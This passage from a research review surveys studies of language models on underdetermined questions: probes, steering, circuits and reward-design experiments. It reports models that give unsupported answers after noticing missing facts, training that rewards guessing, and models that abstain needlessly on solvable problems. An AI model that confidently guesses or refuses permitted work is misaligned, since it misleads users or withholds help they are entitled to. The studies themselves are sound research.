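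A decisive reply can be unbiased when the premises favour an answer without proving it. If someone draws a ball at random from a bag of 99 red balls and one white ball, the premises justify the decisive guess "red". That guess still isn't correct in Venugopal's sense, because the ball could be white.

The bigger problem is that the argument narrows its definition of usefulness. Venugopal first defines it broadly, including whether a reply is relevant, informative and possible to act on. But the proof uses only decisiveness, so a clarifying question or a conditional answer counts as having no utility. That is hard to accept for an answer like "Choose A if the scholarship rewards grades, or B if it rewards need", which follows from the premises, favours neither student, and tells a committee that knows its own rules which student to choose.

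Venugopal concedes that such replies can have "assistive utility", which makes the result much less surprising. The result then means only that a model can't justify naming a winner without a rule for choosing one. The definition of a decisive answer is also unstable. Venugopal's list of possible answers to the question of which of three Indian cities is the best to live in includes "depends on criteria". A model that gave this answer would be decisive under the formal definition, as well as correct and unbiased.

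*Asking What Matters* (2026) also provides direct evidence that asking questions can help. In its test of 250 software problems with missing information, a programming agent solved 22.4% without asking anything and 41.6% when given complete descriptions. Every method of asking questions in the study improved on 22.4%. Information about errors helped the most, but only 10.2% of GPT-5's questions were about errors. A model trained for the task asked about errors in 26.4% of its questions and matched the performance of other methods with fewer questions.

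In these software problems, someone could supply the missing details. The scholarship committee, however, may not have decided how much weight to give grades. In that case, asking could prompt it to decide, but there is no existing fact to find. If the committee needs a name immediately and nobody is available to choose a rule, the model has to choose one itself. Venugopal's argument does apply here, and it is a good reason to state the assumption so that the committee can reject it.

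Venugopal also proposes that the model answer directly if only one answer fits. Otherwise, it should ask if nobody has supplied a criterion, answer conditionally if several criteria are plausible, and state an assumption if the user needs a decision. But the last three conditions overlap, and all of them could apply to the scholarship. The choice among these three responses would also need to depend on how long a reply would take and how much harm a wrong choice could do.

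## What the model's internal signals show

Some models write that a fact is missing and then answer anyway. Others answer without mentioning the gap, and readers can't tell from the reply whether the model detected it. To check, researchers examine the model's activations, the numbers it computes while processing text. The companies behind the leading models don't give outsiders access to activations, so the studies below use open models, none with more than 35 billion parameters. Most of the studies cover "unanswerable" questions, which include underdetermined problems as well as contradictory problems and questions nobody can answer.

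### How a probe works

Each layer of a model produces a list of up to several thousand numbers for every token. If we call this list h, the most common kind of probe multiplies each number by a weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability:

p = σ(w · h + b), where σ(t) = 1 ÷ (1 + e⁻ᵗ).

Researchers collect h for labelled questions, then adjust the probe's weights w and constant b, but not the model itself, until p is high for unanswerable questions and low for answerable ones. They then test the probe on new questions.

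The usual score, AUROC, is the chance that a randomly chosen unanswerable question gets a higher p than a randomly chosen answerable one. Suppose three unanswerable questions get 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, and three answerable ones get 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. The unanswerable question has the higher p in eight of the nine pairs, so the AUROC is 8 ÷ 9, or about 0.89. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

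AUROC measures only how the scores are ranked. If all six scores fell between 0.6 and 0.9 in the same order, the AUROC would still be 0.89, but a rule that flagged questions scoring above 0.5 would flag all six.

A high AUROC also doesn't show that the model uses the information. *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) points out that probes test whether information is present, not whether it affects the output. Activations also reflect the prompt's length, topic and vocabulary, so a probe might pick up a pattern in the wording that later layers ignore. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) therefore compares each probe with a classifier that uses only simple features of the prompt. It says most probing studies omit this control.

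### Do models answer "knowingly"?

Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly*, argue that reasoning models recognise unanswerable problems but fail to act on that recognition. They tested five open models from 2025, since superseded, on 1,000 problems from Synthetic Unanswerable Math. The dataset contains competition problems altered by deleting key information or making it vague, adding unrealistic conditions, swapping in unrelated objects or deleting the question.

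One problem is to compute (1 ⊗ 2) ⊗ 3 minus 1 ⊗ (2 ⊗ 3) without a definition of ⊗. The answer is 0 if ⊗ means addition and −6 if it means subtraction. The prompt included instructions to make no extra assumptions and to reply "I don't know" if information was missing.

On a separate set of 284 checked problems, the abstention rate ranged from 16.9% for R1-Distill-Llama-8B to 54.2% for Qwen3-14B. In the other attempts, the models either gave an unsupported answer or were still reasoning when they reached the 10,000-token limit. R1-Distill-Llama-8B gave unsupported answers in 27.8% of attempts and ran out of tokens in 55.3%.

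Liu and colleagues looked for external evidence of awareness by interrupting failed attempts at several points and asking for a final answer. In more than half of the attempts that had run out of tokens, the model abstained correctly at one of these points, though repeated interruptions gave it many chances to abstain. The models could also often explain the flaw when asked why the problem was unanswerable, but that question reveals that there is a flaw.

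The team trained probes on the model's internal signals, using 2,000 pairs of original and altered problems. The probes averaged their predictions over the reasoning so far, and by the end of the reasoning most were right more than 80% of the time. Their AUROC was 0.88 to 0.94 on the checked set and 0.87 to 0.97 on UMWP, a collection of easier word problems not used in training.

The signal must also be present in many of the attempts where the model failed to abstain. R1-Distill-Llama-8B abstained on only 16.9% of the altered problems. If its probe had ranked those perfectly and the rest at random, its AUROC would have been about 0.17 + 0.83 × 0.5, or 0.58, but it was 0.88.

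However, these probes used activations from the reasoning, which often includes remarks such as "maybe the problem lacks sufficient information". A probe may have detected only these written doubts, which we could find by reading the text. Liu and colleagues did not compare their probes with a classifier trained on the reasoning text.

### Using a probe to prompt abstention

Liu and colleagues also used the probe to intervene. When its estimate passed a threshold, their system cut the reasoning short and inserted an instruction to make no assumptions and to answer "I don't know" if anything necessary was undefined.

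| Model | Correct abstention: before | After | Accuracy on answerable problems: before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 16.9% | 60.9% | 62.0% | 60.9% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 21.1% | 73.9% | 69.7% | 67.3% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 37.0% | 74.3% | 70.4% | 68.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 47.2% | 75.3% | 60.9% | 61.6% |
| Qwen3-14B | 54.2% | 78.2% | 66.6% | 65.0% |

Much of the gain came from attempts that would otherwise have run out of tokens. For R1-Distill-Llama-8B, the rate of running out fell from 55.3% to 23.4%, while the rate of unsupported answers fell from 27.8% to 15.7%.

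Accuracy on answerable problems barely changed, but needless abstentions could still have increased. The models were already failing 30% to 40% of these problems, and replacing a wrong answer with an abstention leaves accuracy unchanged.

The instruction might also have worked without the probe. Liu and colleagues don't report a test in which every problem received the instruction. But Wagner (2026), in *Two Axes of LLM Abstention*, made a similar comparison using 240 questions from Reddit, half of which had a false premise. Wagner's instruction told Llama-3.1-8B to point out any false assumption.

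| When the model received the instruction | False premises challenged | Sound questions challenged |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 0% | 0% |
| Always | 74% | 57% |
| On a random 35% of questions | 26% | 20% |
| On about 35% of questions, selected by a probe | 42% | 14% |

The instruction alone made the model challenge everything more often. Adding the probe made its challenges more selective, but the model still missed more than half of the false premises.

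### Does the same signal appear in different kinds of question?

A probe that detects missing information in general should also work on material it wasn't trained on. In *Knowing When Not to Answer* (which has the same main title as the earlier study of damaged pictures), Kamiński, Galyukshev and colleagues (2026) tested this on six open models with 8 to 31 billion parameters. Their probes used activations from the end of the prompt, before the model had written anything, so they couldn't be detecting doubts the model had already put in writing.

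The team used two datasets for each of three kinds of question. The mathematics problems came from Synthetic Unanswerable Math and UMWP. The reading questions, whose passages may lack the answer, came from SQuAD 2.0 and MuSiQue. The general-knowledge questions came from SelfAware and KUQ, and some of them have no known answer, such as "Did we invent math or discover it?"

Within a dataset, each model's probes had an average AUROC of 0.94 to 0.98. The team then applied them unchanged to other datasets:

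| Trained on → tested on | AUROC across the six models |
|---|---|
| One mathematics set → the other | 0.77–0.97 |
| One reading set → the other | 0.77–0.90 |
| SelfAware → Synthetic Unanswerable Math | 0.46–0.57 |

Transfer between mathematics and reading depended heavily on which layer the probe used, ranging from 0.38 to 0.94 in one comparison between mathematics and SQuAD 2.0.

The poor transfer from SelfAware could mean that models represent "nobody knows" differently from "a fact is missing", or that the probe learned to recognise trivia questions, which would not help with mathematics. The second explanation is plausible because SelfAware takes its answerable and unanswerable questions from different sources, and a classifier that only counted words reached an AUROC of 0.94 on it.

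To check, Kamiński and colleagues removed the part of the activations that word counts could predict. Transfer to the mathematics set then rose to between 0.77 and 0.80 for three models, but stayed between 0.53 and 0.63 for the other three. The researchers consider the question unresolved.

A cutoff that works for one kind of question may not work for another, even when the signal transfers. The team used probes trained on other kinds of question to determine when four of the models should abstain. With a cutoff of 0.5, the probes for Qwen3.5-9B and Granite 4.1 8B flagged 94% to 99% of the mathematics problems and none of the SQuAD 2.0 questions. With these probes, Qwen3.5-9B abstained on 86% of unanswerable questions but also on 64% of answerable ones. For all four models, a one-line instruction about abstaining gave better results overall than the probes.

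### When the facts arrive one at a time

Kamiński and colleagues also built a test of 423 conversations in which a user reveals one fact per turn. The tasks involve school mathematics, short computer programs and sentences written from data. The 1,661 turns are labelled underspecified until the user has supplied every essential fact. In 21% of the conversations, the user does so before the last turn, so a model can't rely on always waiting until the end.

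Probes trained on single questions failed on these conversations. At the layers where they normally worked best, their AUROC was only 0.20 to 0.55 in three of the four models tested. Probes trained on other conversations reached about 0.93, but so did a rule based only on how far through the conversation the turn was. When the team compared turns at the same position in their conversations, these probes averaged about 0.80 and a word-counting classifier scored 0.79.

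The team then used the conversation-trained probes to decide when a model should ask a question. A simulated user answered each question with one of the remaining facts. In one problem, Maria bakes 6 trays of 12 muffins, gives away a quarter and sells the rest for $2 each, raising $108. Qwen3.5-9B was first told the number of trays, then asked for the number per tray and the price. The probe did not flag the next turn as needing a question, and the model answered $144. When the user mentioned the donation, the model corrected its answer to $108.

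These premature answers did little harm because the models usually revised them. The table shows how often each method led to a correct final result.

| Method | Qwen3.5-9B | Granite 4.1 8B | Gemma 4 12B | Ministral 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 76.4% | 59.8% | 50.6% | 81.1% |
| Ask at random turns | 51.0% | 53.7% | 30.0% | 58.4% |
| Ask when the probe flags a turn | 69.3% | 68.1% | 58.4% | 85.3% |
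| Ask at every underspecified turn | 72.1% | 68.1% | 66.0% | 86.1% |
| Restate all the user's messages before answering | 83.7% | 82.5% | 63.1% | 85.6% |

Between 74% and 88% of the turns the probe flagged were underspecified, compared with 54% to 58% of random turns. Perfect detection would have raised success by less than 8 percentage points, and Qwen3.5-9B still did worse with it than with no intervention. Kamiński and colleagues conclude that the remaining gap comes mostly from how models use a clarification.

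Persistent questioning also seems to matter. All four models did better when made to ask until the user had no facts left than they did with perfect detection. A real system couldn't follow this rule because it wouldn't know how many facts the user still had.

### Changing the signal

Researchers have to change a signal to find out whether it affects the reply. Lavi, Milo and Geva (2025), in *Detecting (Un)answerability in Large Language Models with Linear Directions*, took a model's average activations for unanswerable reading questions and subtracted the average for answerable ones. They then added this difference to the activations, or subtracted it, as the model processed each question.

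Adding it at full strength raised average abstention to 96.8% on unanswerable questions and 95.2% on answerable ones. Subtracting it lowered abstention to 19.4% and 2.0%, respectively. Adding it therefore increased abstention almost regardless of whether the question had an answer. Part of this effect was by design, because Lavi and colleagues had picked the layer and position where the change most favoured the word "unanswerable".

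Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, looked for the parts of a model that influence this choice. They studied ten models with 3 to 14 billion parameters on questions from KUQ, SQuAD 2.0 and MuSiQue. A model gives every possible next token a score, and they defined a margin from these scores:

Δ = (highest score of a token that starts an answer) − (highest score of a token that starts an abstention).

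Seventeen tokens, including "Unfortunately", count as starting an abstention, and all others, such as "Paris", count as starting an answer. If "Paris" scores 12 and "Unfortunately" scores 9, the margin is +3 and the model is likely to answer. The sign of the margin correctly indicated whether the full reply was an answer or an abstention in 97.6% of cases.

Each final score is a sum of contributions from the model's attention heads, which move information between tokens, and its MLP layers, which process each token separately. The margin is therefore also a sum, Δ = κ + v₁ + v₂ + … + v_K, where each v is one component's contribution and κ is the remainder.

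Nguyen and colleagues attached an adjustable gate to each promising component, from 0 (off) to 1 (fully on). They trained the gates to raise the margin on answerable questions and lower it on unanswerable ones. In one run they also pushed all the gates to open, and in another they pushed them to close. They labelled components "commitment-promoting" if their gates stayed open despite the pressure to close, and "abstention-promoting" if their gates stayed closed despite the pressure to open. The two groups together made up 2.0% to 11.8% of each model's components.

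The labels "commitment-promoting" and "abstention-promoting" are misleading. A component counts as commitment-promoting if it pushes harder towards answering when the question is answerable, which helps to separate answerable questions from unanswerable ones. The paper gives the example of a component that adds about 0.3 to the margin on answerable questions and 1.5 on unanswerable ones. This component pushes the model to answer both kinds, but it counts as abstention-promoting because it pushes harder on the unanswerable ones.

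This explains why removing the "commitment-promoting" components surprisingly switched 31.7% of all decisions from abstaining to answering, and only 3.4% from answering to abstaining. Removing them also lowered the margin's AUROC by 0.17 on average, compared with 0.07 for random components.

Tripling the components' outputs traded one error for the other:

| Change | Unsupported answers | Needless abstentions |
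|---|---|---|
| None | 29.6% | 32.0% |
| "Commitment-promoting" outputs tripled | 41.8% | 21.0% |
| "Abstention-promoting" outputs tripled | 19.7% | 41.5% |

When Nguyen and colleagues multiplied the first group's outputs by 1,000, needless abstention almost disappeared, but doing the same to the second group only reduced unsupported answers to about 26%. They conclude that the model's tendency to answer is stronger than its later corrections. But such a large change may simply disrupt the model, and an arbitrary token from a disrupted model will nearly always count as an answer.

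A small classifier trained on the components' separate contributions made the right choice in 81.4% of cases, compared with 69.2% for the sign of the margin. Needless abstentions fell from 32.0% to 12.7%, which implies that unsupported answers fell from 29.6% to about 25%. A similar classifier using random components was right in only 69.4% of cases, so the selected components contained useful information that was lost when the model added all the contributions together.

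### Answers that may not use the picture

Asadi and colleagues found that models often describe pictures they were never given. *Mirage Probes* (Ben-Levi, Goldfeder and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a model may also ignore a picture it did receive. The researchers trained probes on Ovis2.5-2B and a 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model.

We can't directly observe whether an answer relied on the picture, so the team used behaviour as a proxy. They labelled an answer "mirage-like" if the model gave the same answer in similar words without the picture, and "non-mirage-like" if the model said it couldn't tell without the picture. This can mislabel sound answers, because a model might guess "no pneumonia" without an X-ray, then give the same answer after examining one of healthy lungs.

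To limit the influence of wording, the team paired rephrasings of the same question that led to different labels. The table compares simple probes with a classifier given only the words of the reply. Random guessing would be right half the time.

| Test | Ovis probe | Ovis words only | Qwen probe | Qwen words only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VQA-RAD (medical scans) | 75.0% | 61.9% | 72.0% | 59.1% |
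| MMMU-Pro (university subjects) | 65.0% | 57.7% | 57.8% | 54.8% |
| MedXpertQA (medical exams) | 68.0% | 66.7% | 57.2% | 45.5% |

The evidence is strongest for the medical scans. The Ovis result on MedXpertQA is based on only 18 paired examples, and the probe barely beat the word classifier. On a larger, unpaired set, the word classifier usually did better than these probes.

Probes trained on the difference between activations with and without the picture did much better, reaching accuracies as high as 98%. But the labels also came from comparing the model's behaviour with and without the picture, so these probes may have detected whatever produced the label. Ben-Levi and colleagues acknowledge that their evidence is correlational.

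### Knowledge, wording or traces of editing?

Differences in wording explain much of the highest probe scores on general-knowledge questions. Wagner's probes reached an AUROC of 0.97 to 0.99 on SelfAware, but a classifier that only counted words reached 0.87. On the Reddit questions, where the sound and faulty questions came from the same source, similar probes scored 0.69 to 0.73 and word counts scored 0.59. Asking the models directly whether a question's premise was sound gave at most 0.67. The activations therefore seem to contain some information missing from the models' answers, but much less than the SelfAware results suggest.

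Wording is a weaker explanation for the probes' success on problems with missing information. The probes did well on Synthetic Unanswerable Math, which pairs each altered problem with a nearly identical original, while Kamiński and colleagues' word classifier scored only 0.24. A score that far below 0.5 probably means that the classifier had often seen one version of a problem in training and wrongly gave the other the same label.

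Traces of editing are harder to rule out. An altered problem may contain a vague phrase or an abrupt jump that does not show up in word counts, and two edited mathematics sets could share such flaws. The transfer between reading sets is better evidence, because the two sets make questions unanswerable in different ways. SQuAD 2.0 adds new questions to existing passages, while MuSiQue keeps the question and replaces a paragraph needed to answer it. A probe that works on both is probably detecting a mismatch between the question and the information supplied.

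A probe that responds to missing information might also flag questions that can be answered without that information, such as the value of 2x + 2y when x + y = 10, so responding to missing information isn't the same as detecting that a problem is underdetermined. None of the single-question datasets in these studies systematically includes such questions. The closest cases are conversations that become answerable before the user has revealed every fact, but on the whole conversation test, word counts did about as well as the probes.

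## How training creates and repairs the habit of answering anyway

Developers train reasoning models largely by reinforcement learning. The model attempts a problem several times, a program scores each attempt, and training makes the high-scoring attempts more likely. In mathematics, an attempt usually scores 1 if the final answer matches the answer key and 0 if it doesn't. This scoring doesn't reward the model for abstaining, even if its activations contain a signal that the problem is missing information.

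### Why guessing pays

Suppose a correct answer earns one point, while a wrong answer or "I don't know" earns nothing. If a model's best answer has a 5% chance of being right, giving it earns 0.05 points on average. In general, a guess with chance q of being right earns q points on average, so abstaining can't earn more than guessing.

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, argue that tests which measure only accuracy reward guessing. An earlier version, *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), reviews the tests behind popular leaderboards. Only WildBench gave any credit for expressing uncertainty, and that credit was minimal.

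One remedy is to give a model partial credit for abstaining. If "I don't know" earns 0.3 points, abstaining scores better on average whenever the chance of being right is below 30%. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility* (2026) reports that a moderate reward for abstaining can greatly reduce wrong answers without a severe loss of accuracy, particularly in larger models. But the credit is the same whether the problem is too hard for the model or lacks a fact that anyone would need to solve it.

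Ordinary training problems all have answers, so this argument explains only why a model would stop abstaining on solvable problems. We need experiments to find out whether the habit of answering carries over to underdetermined problems.

### Before and after reasoning training

*AbstentionBench*, released in June 2025, combines 20 datasets containing more than 35,000 unanswerable questions. Some lack necessary information, and others have false premises, unknown answers or answers that depend on personal opinion. Kirichenko and colleagues tested 20 models, mostly from 2024, so the scores are out of date. Larger models were hardly better at abstaining. Llama models with 8 billion and 405 billion parameters had almost the same average recall (the share of unanswerable questions on which they abstained).

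The team compared two reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B and s1.1-32B, with the ordinary models they were built from. Recall was 24% lower on average in the reasoning models. It also fell on mathematics and science questions, even though s1.1 had become more accurate on the solvable ones.

This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of reinforcement learning, because the developers of both models had trained them to imitate reasoning written by DeepSeek-R1. Tülu 3, an open family of models, provides a better test because its developers released a copy after each stage of training. In the first stage, the model imitates example replies. In the second, it learns which of two replies people prefer. In the third, reinforcement learning rewards answers that a program can check. The first two stages raised recall for most kinds of question, and the third lowered it.

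Questions with missing context were an exception, because recall on them dropped sharply in the first stage, before any reinforcement learning. Kirichenko and colleagues suggest that the example replies covered too few such questions. Rewards for correct answers therefore only partly explain why models give unsupported answers to underdetermined problems.

Raising s1.1's reasoning limit from 512 to 4,096 tokens improved accuracy but not recall, which stayed about the same on altered GSM8K problems and fell on UMWP. Results for OpenAI's o1 were mixed.

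A prompt describing when not to answer raised recall for both ordinary and reasoning models. Precision didn't fall much and was generally high throughout the study, but it doesn't measure how often a model abstains on an answerable question.

### The hallucination tax

Song, Shi and Zhao (2025), in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, directly measured the effect of reinforcement learning. The "tax" is the willingness to abstain that models lose when training rewards only correct answers. The researchers trained four open models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters on about 40,000 competition problems, each with an instruction to reply "I don't know" if the model didn't know the answer.

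Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct abstained on 30% of the unanswerable problems from UMWP before training and 8% afterwards. The paper's summary reports drops of more than 80%, but these are relative, and the models hadn't abstained very often to begin with.

In one of the unanswerable problems, consecutive positive integers are written on a blackboard, someone erases one, and the average of the rest is 35 7/17. In the original problem, the numbers start at 1, so they run from 1 to 69 and the erased number is 7. With that fact removed, a model trained only on solvable problems assumed that there were 18 numbers and concluded that they ran from 27 to 44 and that the erased number was 37. Both 7 and 37 fit the altered problem, so the answer 37 is unsupported.

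*Ask, Condition or Abstain* reports a similar effect in newer models. Reinforcement learning on solvable problems raised Qwen3-8B's GSM8K accuracy from 83.7% to 93.9%, but the model's score on missing-premise problems fell from 22.8 to 8.7 out of 100. For Qwen3-14B, that score fell from 29.2 to 5.3.

### Adding unanswerable problems to the training

An obvious repair is to include the difficult cases in training, as with the blank and wrong pictures used to train TIDE. Song and colleagues built the Synthetic Unanswerable Math dataset by having o3-mini turn solvable problems into unanswerable ones. The model could choose the type of alteration, or decline if no alteration would look natural.

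Two of the researchers checked 300 samples and judged 86.9% of the alterations correct. If that rate holds for the whole dataset, about one in eight alterations was faulty. Some of the faulty problems may still have been solvable, in which case training rewarded needless abstention. The two reviewers reached only moderate agreement even after discussing their differences, so the labels are also hard to settle.

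The team then repeated the training with 10% of the problems replaced by unanswerable versions. A correct answer to a solvable problem earned 1 point, as did "I don't know" on an unanswerable one. Any other response earned 0. The table compares the results of training on only solvable problems with the results of training on the mixture.

| Model | Abstention, UMWP | Abstention, SelfAware | Accuracy, GSM8K | Accuracy, AMC 2023 |
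|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1% → 81% | 1% → 94% | 90% → 88% | 55% → 47% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 8% → 85% | 9% → 99% | 90% → 85% | 57% → 50% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0% → 79% | 1% → 70% | 83% → 79% | 15% → 12% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 0% → 4% | 16% → 35% | 80% → 80% | 57% → 47% |

The three larger models learned to abstain, but the smallest needed a mixture with 30% unanswerable problems. A mixture with 1% had little effect on any model. When half the problems were unanswerable, Song and colleagues found that average accuracy on solvable problems fell from about 55% to 45% for Qwen2.5-7B and from about 36% to 25% for Llama.

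They didn't report needless abstention separately. Some of the lost accuracy may come from needless abstentions and some from ordinary mistakes.

The team tested the models on SelfAware, a set of general-knowledge questions, but used only its unanswerable ones, such as where all aliens are located. The improvement there doesn't establish that the training carried over to a new domain, because we can't tell whether the models would still have answered an ordinary factual question.

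*Ask, Condition or Abstain* applied the same recipe to Qwen3-8B. The missing-premise score rose to 48.7, while GSM8K accuracy was 5.8 percentage points lower than after training on solvable problems alone. The paper also proposes a reward that distinguishes between kinds of reply:

| Reply to a missing-premise problem | Reward |
|---|---|
| Asks for the missing fact | 1 |
| Gives a formula with the missing fact as a variable | 0.6 |
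| Abstains | 0.3 |
| Answers on a stated assumption | −0.3 |
| Answers on an unstated assumption | −1 |

With this reward and about 30% missing-premise problems in the training data, Qwen3-8B scored 51.7 on missing-premise problems, only 3 points higher than with the simpler recipe, and lost only 2.4 points on GSM8K. The difference was larger for Qwen3-14B, which scored 57.2 with the new reward and 49.4 with the simpler recipe. This is better evidence that the new reward led to more useful replies. Abstention increased early in training, while questions and conditional answers became common more gradually.

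The researchers checked for excessive caution by measuring accuracy on two sets of solvable problems. Compared with answer-only training, accuracy was unchanged at 59.0% on one set and fell from 56.0% to 53.7% on the other. They didn't count how often the model abstained needlessly. Their missing-premise test includes logic and everyday problems as well as mathematics, but the problems were altered in ways that resemble the training data, so the test gives only limited evidence about performance in new domains.

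### Noticing a gap and acting on it

A model that answers an underdetermined question may have missed the gap, or noticed it and answered anyway. In May 2026, Gu and colleagues separated these failures with three measures:

- The detection rate is the share of underdetermined questions for which the model's reply or reasoning recognises that something is missing.
- The overall abstention rate is the share for which the final reply abstains.
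- Abstention at detection is the share of detected gaps that lead to abstention.

They estimated the third measure by dividing the second by the first. This works only if every model that abstains has also detected the gap, which was true in all 200 abstentions they checked by hand.

The team tested open and closed models, which usually solved complete problems but abstained on only 18.6% to 41.4% of underdetermined ones. They further trained two open models, Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, using complete problems and the missing-premise dataset that includes the Kyle problem.

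In a setup called plain reinforcement learning, the model earned 1 point for solving a complete problem or abstaining on an incomplete one, and lost 1 point for abstaining needlessly. This training raised Qwen3-Thinking's abstention rate from 21.1% to 63.6%, while its rate of detecting missing information reached 77.8%. The DeepSeek model's abstention rate rose from 18.6% to 52.7%, and its detection rate reached 64.7%. Both models therefore still answered some questions after noticing that information was missing.

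The size of this gap for Qwen3-Thinking is uncertain. The paper's results tables give its detection rate as 69.4% rather than 77.8%, which would make the gap 5.8 percentage points rather than 14.2. The table below uses the lower detection rate. It also includes an untrained model prompted to check for missing information first, and Judge-Then-Solve, the team's method.

| Model and method | Missed the gap | Noticed it but answered | Abstained |
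|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek, original | 54.7% | 26.7% | 18.6% |
| DeepSeek, prompt | 43.5% | 3.8% | 52.7% |
| DeepSeek, plain reinforcement learning | 35.3% | 12.0% | 52.7% |
| DeepSeek, Judge-Then-Solve | 11.3% | 0.2% | 88.5% |
| Qwen3-Thinking, original | 47.1% | 31.8% | 21.1% |
| Qwen3-Thinking, prompt | 27.2% | 7.0% | 65.8% |
| Qwen3-Thinking, plain reinforcement learning | 30.6% | 5.8% | 63.6% |
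| Qwen3-Thinking, Judge-Then-Solve | 27.1% | 0.5% | 72.4% |

Even in the original models, failing to notice the gap was more common than noticing it and answering anyway. After plain reinforcement learning, failing to notice it was the main failure, whichever detection rate we use for Qwen3-Thinking. The prompt alone did about as well as this training, which means much of the improvement was possible without changing the model.

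### How Judge-Then-Solve works

Judge-Then-Solve makes the model decide whether a problem is answerable before it tries to solve it. The model first lists the known information and what it must find. It then checks whether anything necessary is missing and writes a verdict of "answerable" or "unanswerable". If the verdict is "unanswerable", the model must stop reasoning and abstain. Otherwise, it solves the problem as usual.

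In one example, Jenny gives a third of a pizza to Bill and a quarter to Mark, then eats two slices. The task is to find how many slices remain. The model identifies the total number of slices as missing information needed to relate the fractions to the two slices, and it abstains. Abstaining is correct because 3 slices would remain from a 12-slice pizza and 8 from a 24-slice pizza.

The team first trained the models to imitate 1,091 replies in this format, which GPT-5.2 had written. They then used reinforcement learning with a reward made of four parts:

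- **Format:** 1 point if the reply has the required structure, including an immediate stop after a verdict of "unanswerable".
- **Consistency:** 1 point if the final reply does what the verdict implies.
- **Task:** 1 point for solving a complete problem or abstaining on an incomplete one, and −1 for abstaining on a complete one. Other replies earn 0. This part applies only if the reply has earned the first two.
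- **Length:** between −0.1 and 0.1 points, for failed replies only. Shorter replies score better if the model should have abstained, and longer ones score better if it should have solved the problem.

After this training, both models abstained in more than 99% of the cases where they had noticed a gap. The format requires a model to abstain once it has written "unanswerable", so the method's effect on detection is more informative. Detection reached 88.7% for the DeepSeek model, compared with 64.7% with plain reinforcement learning. For Qwen3-Thinking it was 72.9%, almost the same as with the prompt.

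The average length of replies to underdetermined questions also fell, from 2,606 to 349 tokens for the DeepSeek model and from 2,839 to 343 for Qwen3-Thinking.

### The cost on solvable problems

Gu and colleagues measured needless abstention. The original models answered every solvable problem. After Judge-Then-Solve training, the DeepSeek model abstained on 7.6% of them and Qwen3-Thinking on 5.3%. With plain reinforcement learning, which used the same task reward, the rates were 0.6% and 1.0%.

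The required format probably accounts for much of this difference. After learning the format by imitation, but before reinforcement learning, the DeepSeek model abstained needlessly on 11.1% of solvable problems and Qwen3-Thinking on 23.2%. Reinforcement learning then reduced these needless abstentions. A model that must classify a problem as solvable or unsolvable before working on it might also reject one whose missing facts aren't needed, such as finding 2x + 2y when x + y = 10. The study doesn't report results for such problems separately.

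The reported share of correct replies on solvable problems fell from 91.8% to 86.8% for the DeepSeek model and from 97.5% to 93.4% for Qwen3-Thinking. The full loss may be larger. One intermediate version has a correct rate of 89.0% but answered only 76.8% of the problems, so its rate must exclude abstentions. If the other rates do too, the final models correctly solved about 80% and 88% of all the solvable problems.

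Gu and colleagues argue that this is an acceptable trade-off where an unsupported answer could do harm, and that the models give more correct answers per token. Their case is stronger for the DeepSeek model than for Qwen3-Thinking. A version of Qwen3-Thinking trained with a warm-up and the length reward, but without the Judge-Then-Solve format, abstained on 69.2% of underdetermined questions and 1.6% of solvable ones. The final method raised these rates to 72.4% and 5.3%, so it added about as much needless abstention as correct abstention. The team ran each training setup only once, so small differences are hard to interpret.

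The training was mainly mathematical, but the evaluation includes history, science and medical questions. The paper combines the results on these questions with the scores on the original dataset, so we can't tell whether the gains carry over to new domains. We also can't tell how much the models improved at medical questions, the paper's main example of where abstention matters.

The team also checked whether missing-premise training harms performance on difficult solvable problems. They gave the models eight attempts at each of 450 competition problems. After plain reinforcement learning, Qwen3-Thinking solved two more problems than before and the DeepSeek model solved five more. These gains are too small to show an improvement, but they suggest that the training didn't do much harm. The team didn't report the same test for Judge-Then-Solve.

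### When does abstaining pay?

We can calculate how certain a model must be that information is missing before abstaining earns more task reward than answering. Let p be the chance that information is missing, and q the chance that the model would solve the problem if it were complete.

Abstaining earns 1 point if information is missing and loses 1 if it isn't, so its average reward is

p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1.

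Answering earns a point only if the problem is complete and the model solves it, so its average reward is (1 − p)q. Abstaining pays when

2p − 1 > (1 − p)q, which rearranges to p > (1 + q) ÷ (2 + q).

If the model has no chance of solving the problem, abstaining has the higher expected reward once the probability that information is missing exceeds one-half. If the model would certainly solve a complete version, the threshold rises to two-thirds. The format and consistency rewards don't change this, because a well-formed reply earns both whether it answers or abstains. The length reward could move the threshold slightly.

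The penalty for needless abstention makes a large difference. If the penalty is c instead of 1, the threshold becomes

p > (c + q) ÷ (1 + c + q).

| Penalty for needless abstention | q = 0 | q = 0.5 | q = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (Song and colleagues) | 0% | 33% | 50% |
| 0.5 | 33% | 50% | 60% |
| 1 (Gu and colleagues) | 50% | 60% | 67% |

With no penalty for abstaining on solvable problems, a model that can't solve a problem should abstain if there is any chance that information is missing. This encourages the confusion that Ren and colleagues found between a model's own limits and a flaw in the question. A penalty reduces the problem but doesn't remove it, because a weaker solver should always abstain at a lower probability of missing information than a stronger one.

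The formula may also help explain why accuracy fell when Song and colleagues made half of the training problems unanswerable. If a model couldn't tell which problems were unanswerable, p would be one-half for every problem. With no penalty, always abstaining would then earn at least as much as always answering, however good the model was at mathematics. If only 10% of problems were unanswerable, always abstaining would earn more only if the model solved fewer than one in nine of the answerable problems.

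### Penalising false verdicts of "unsolvable"

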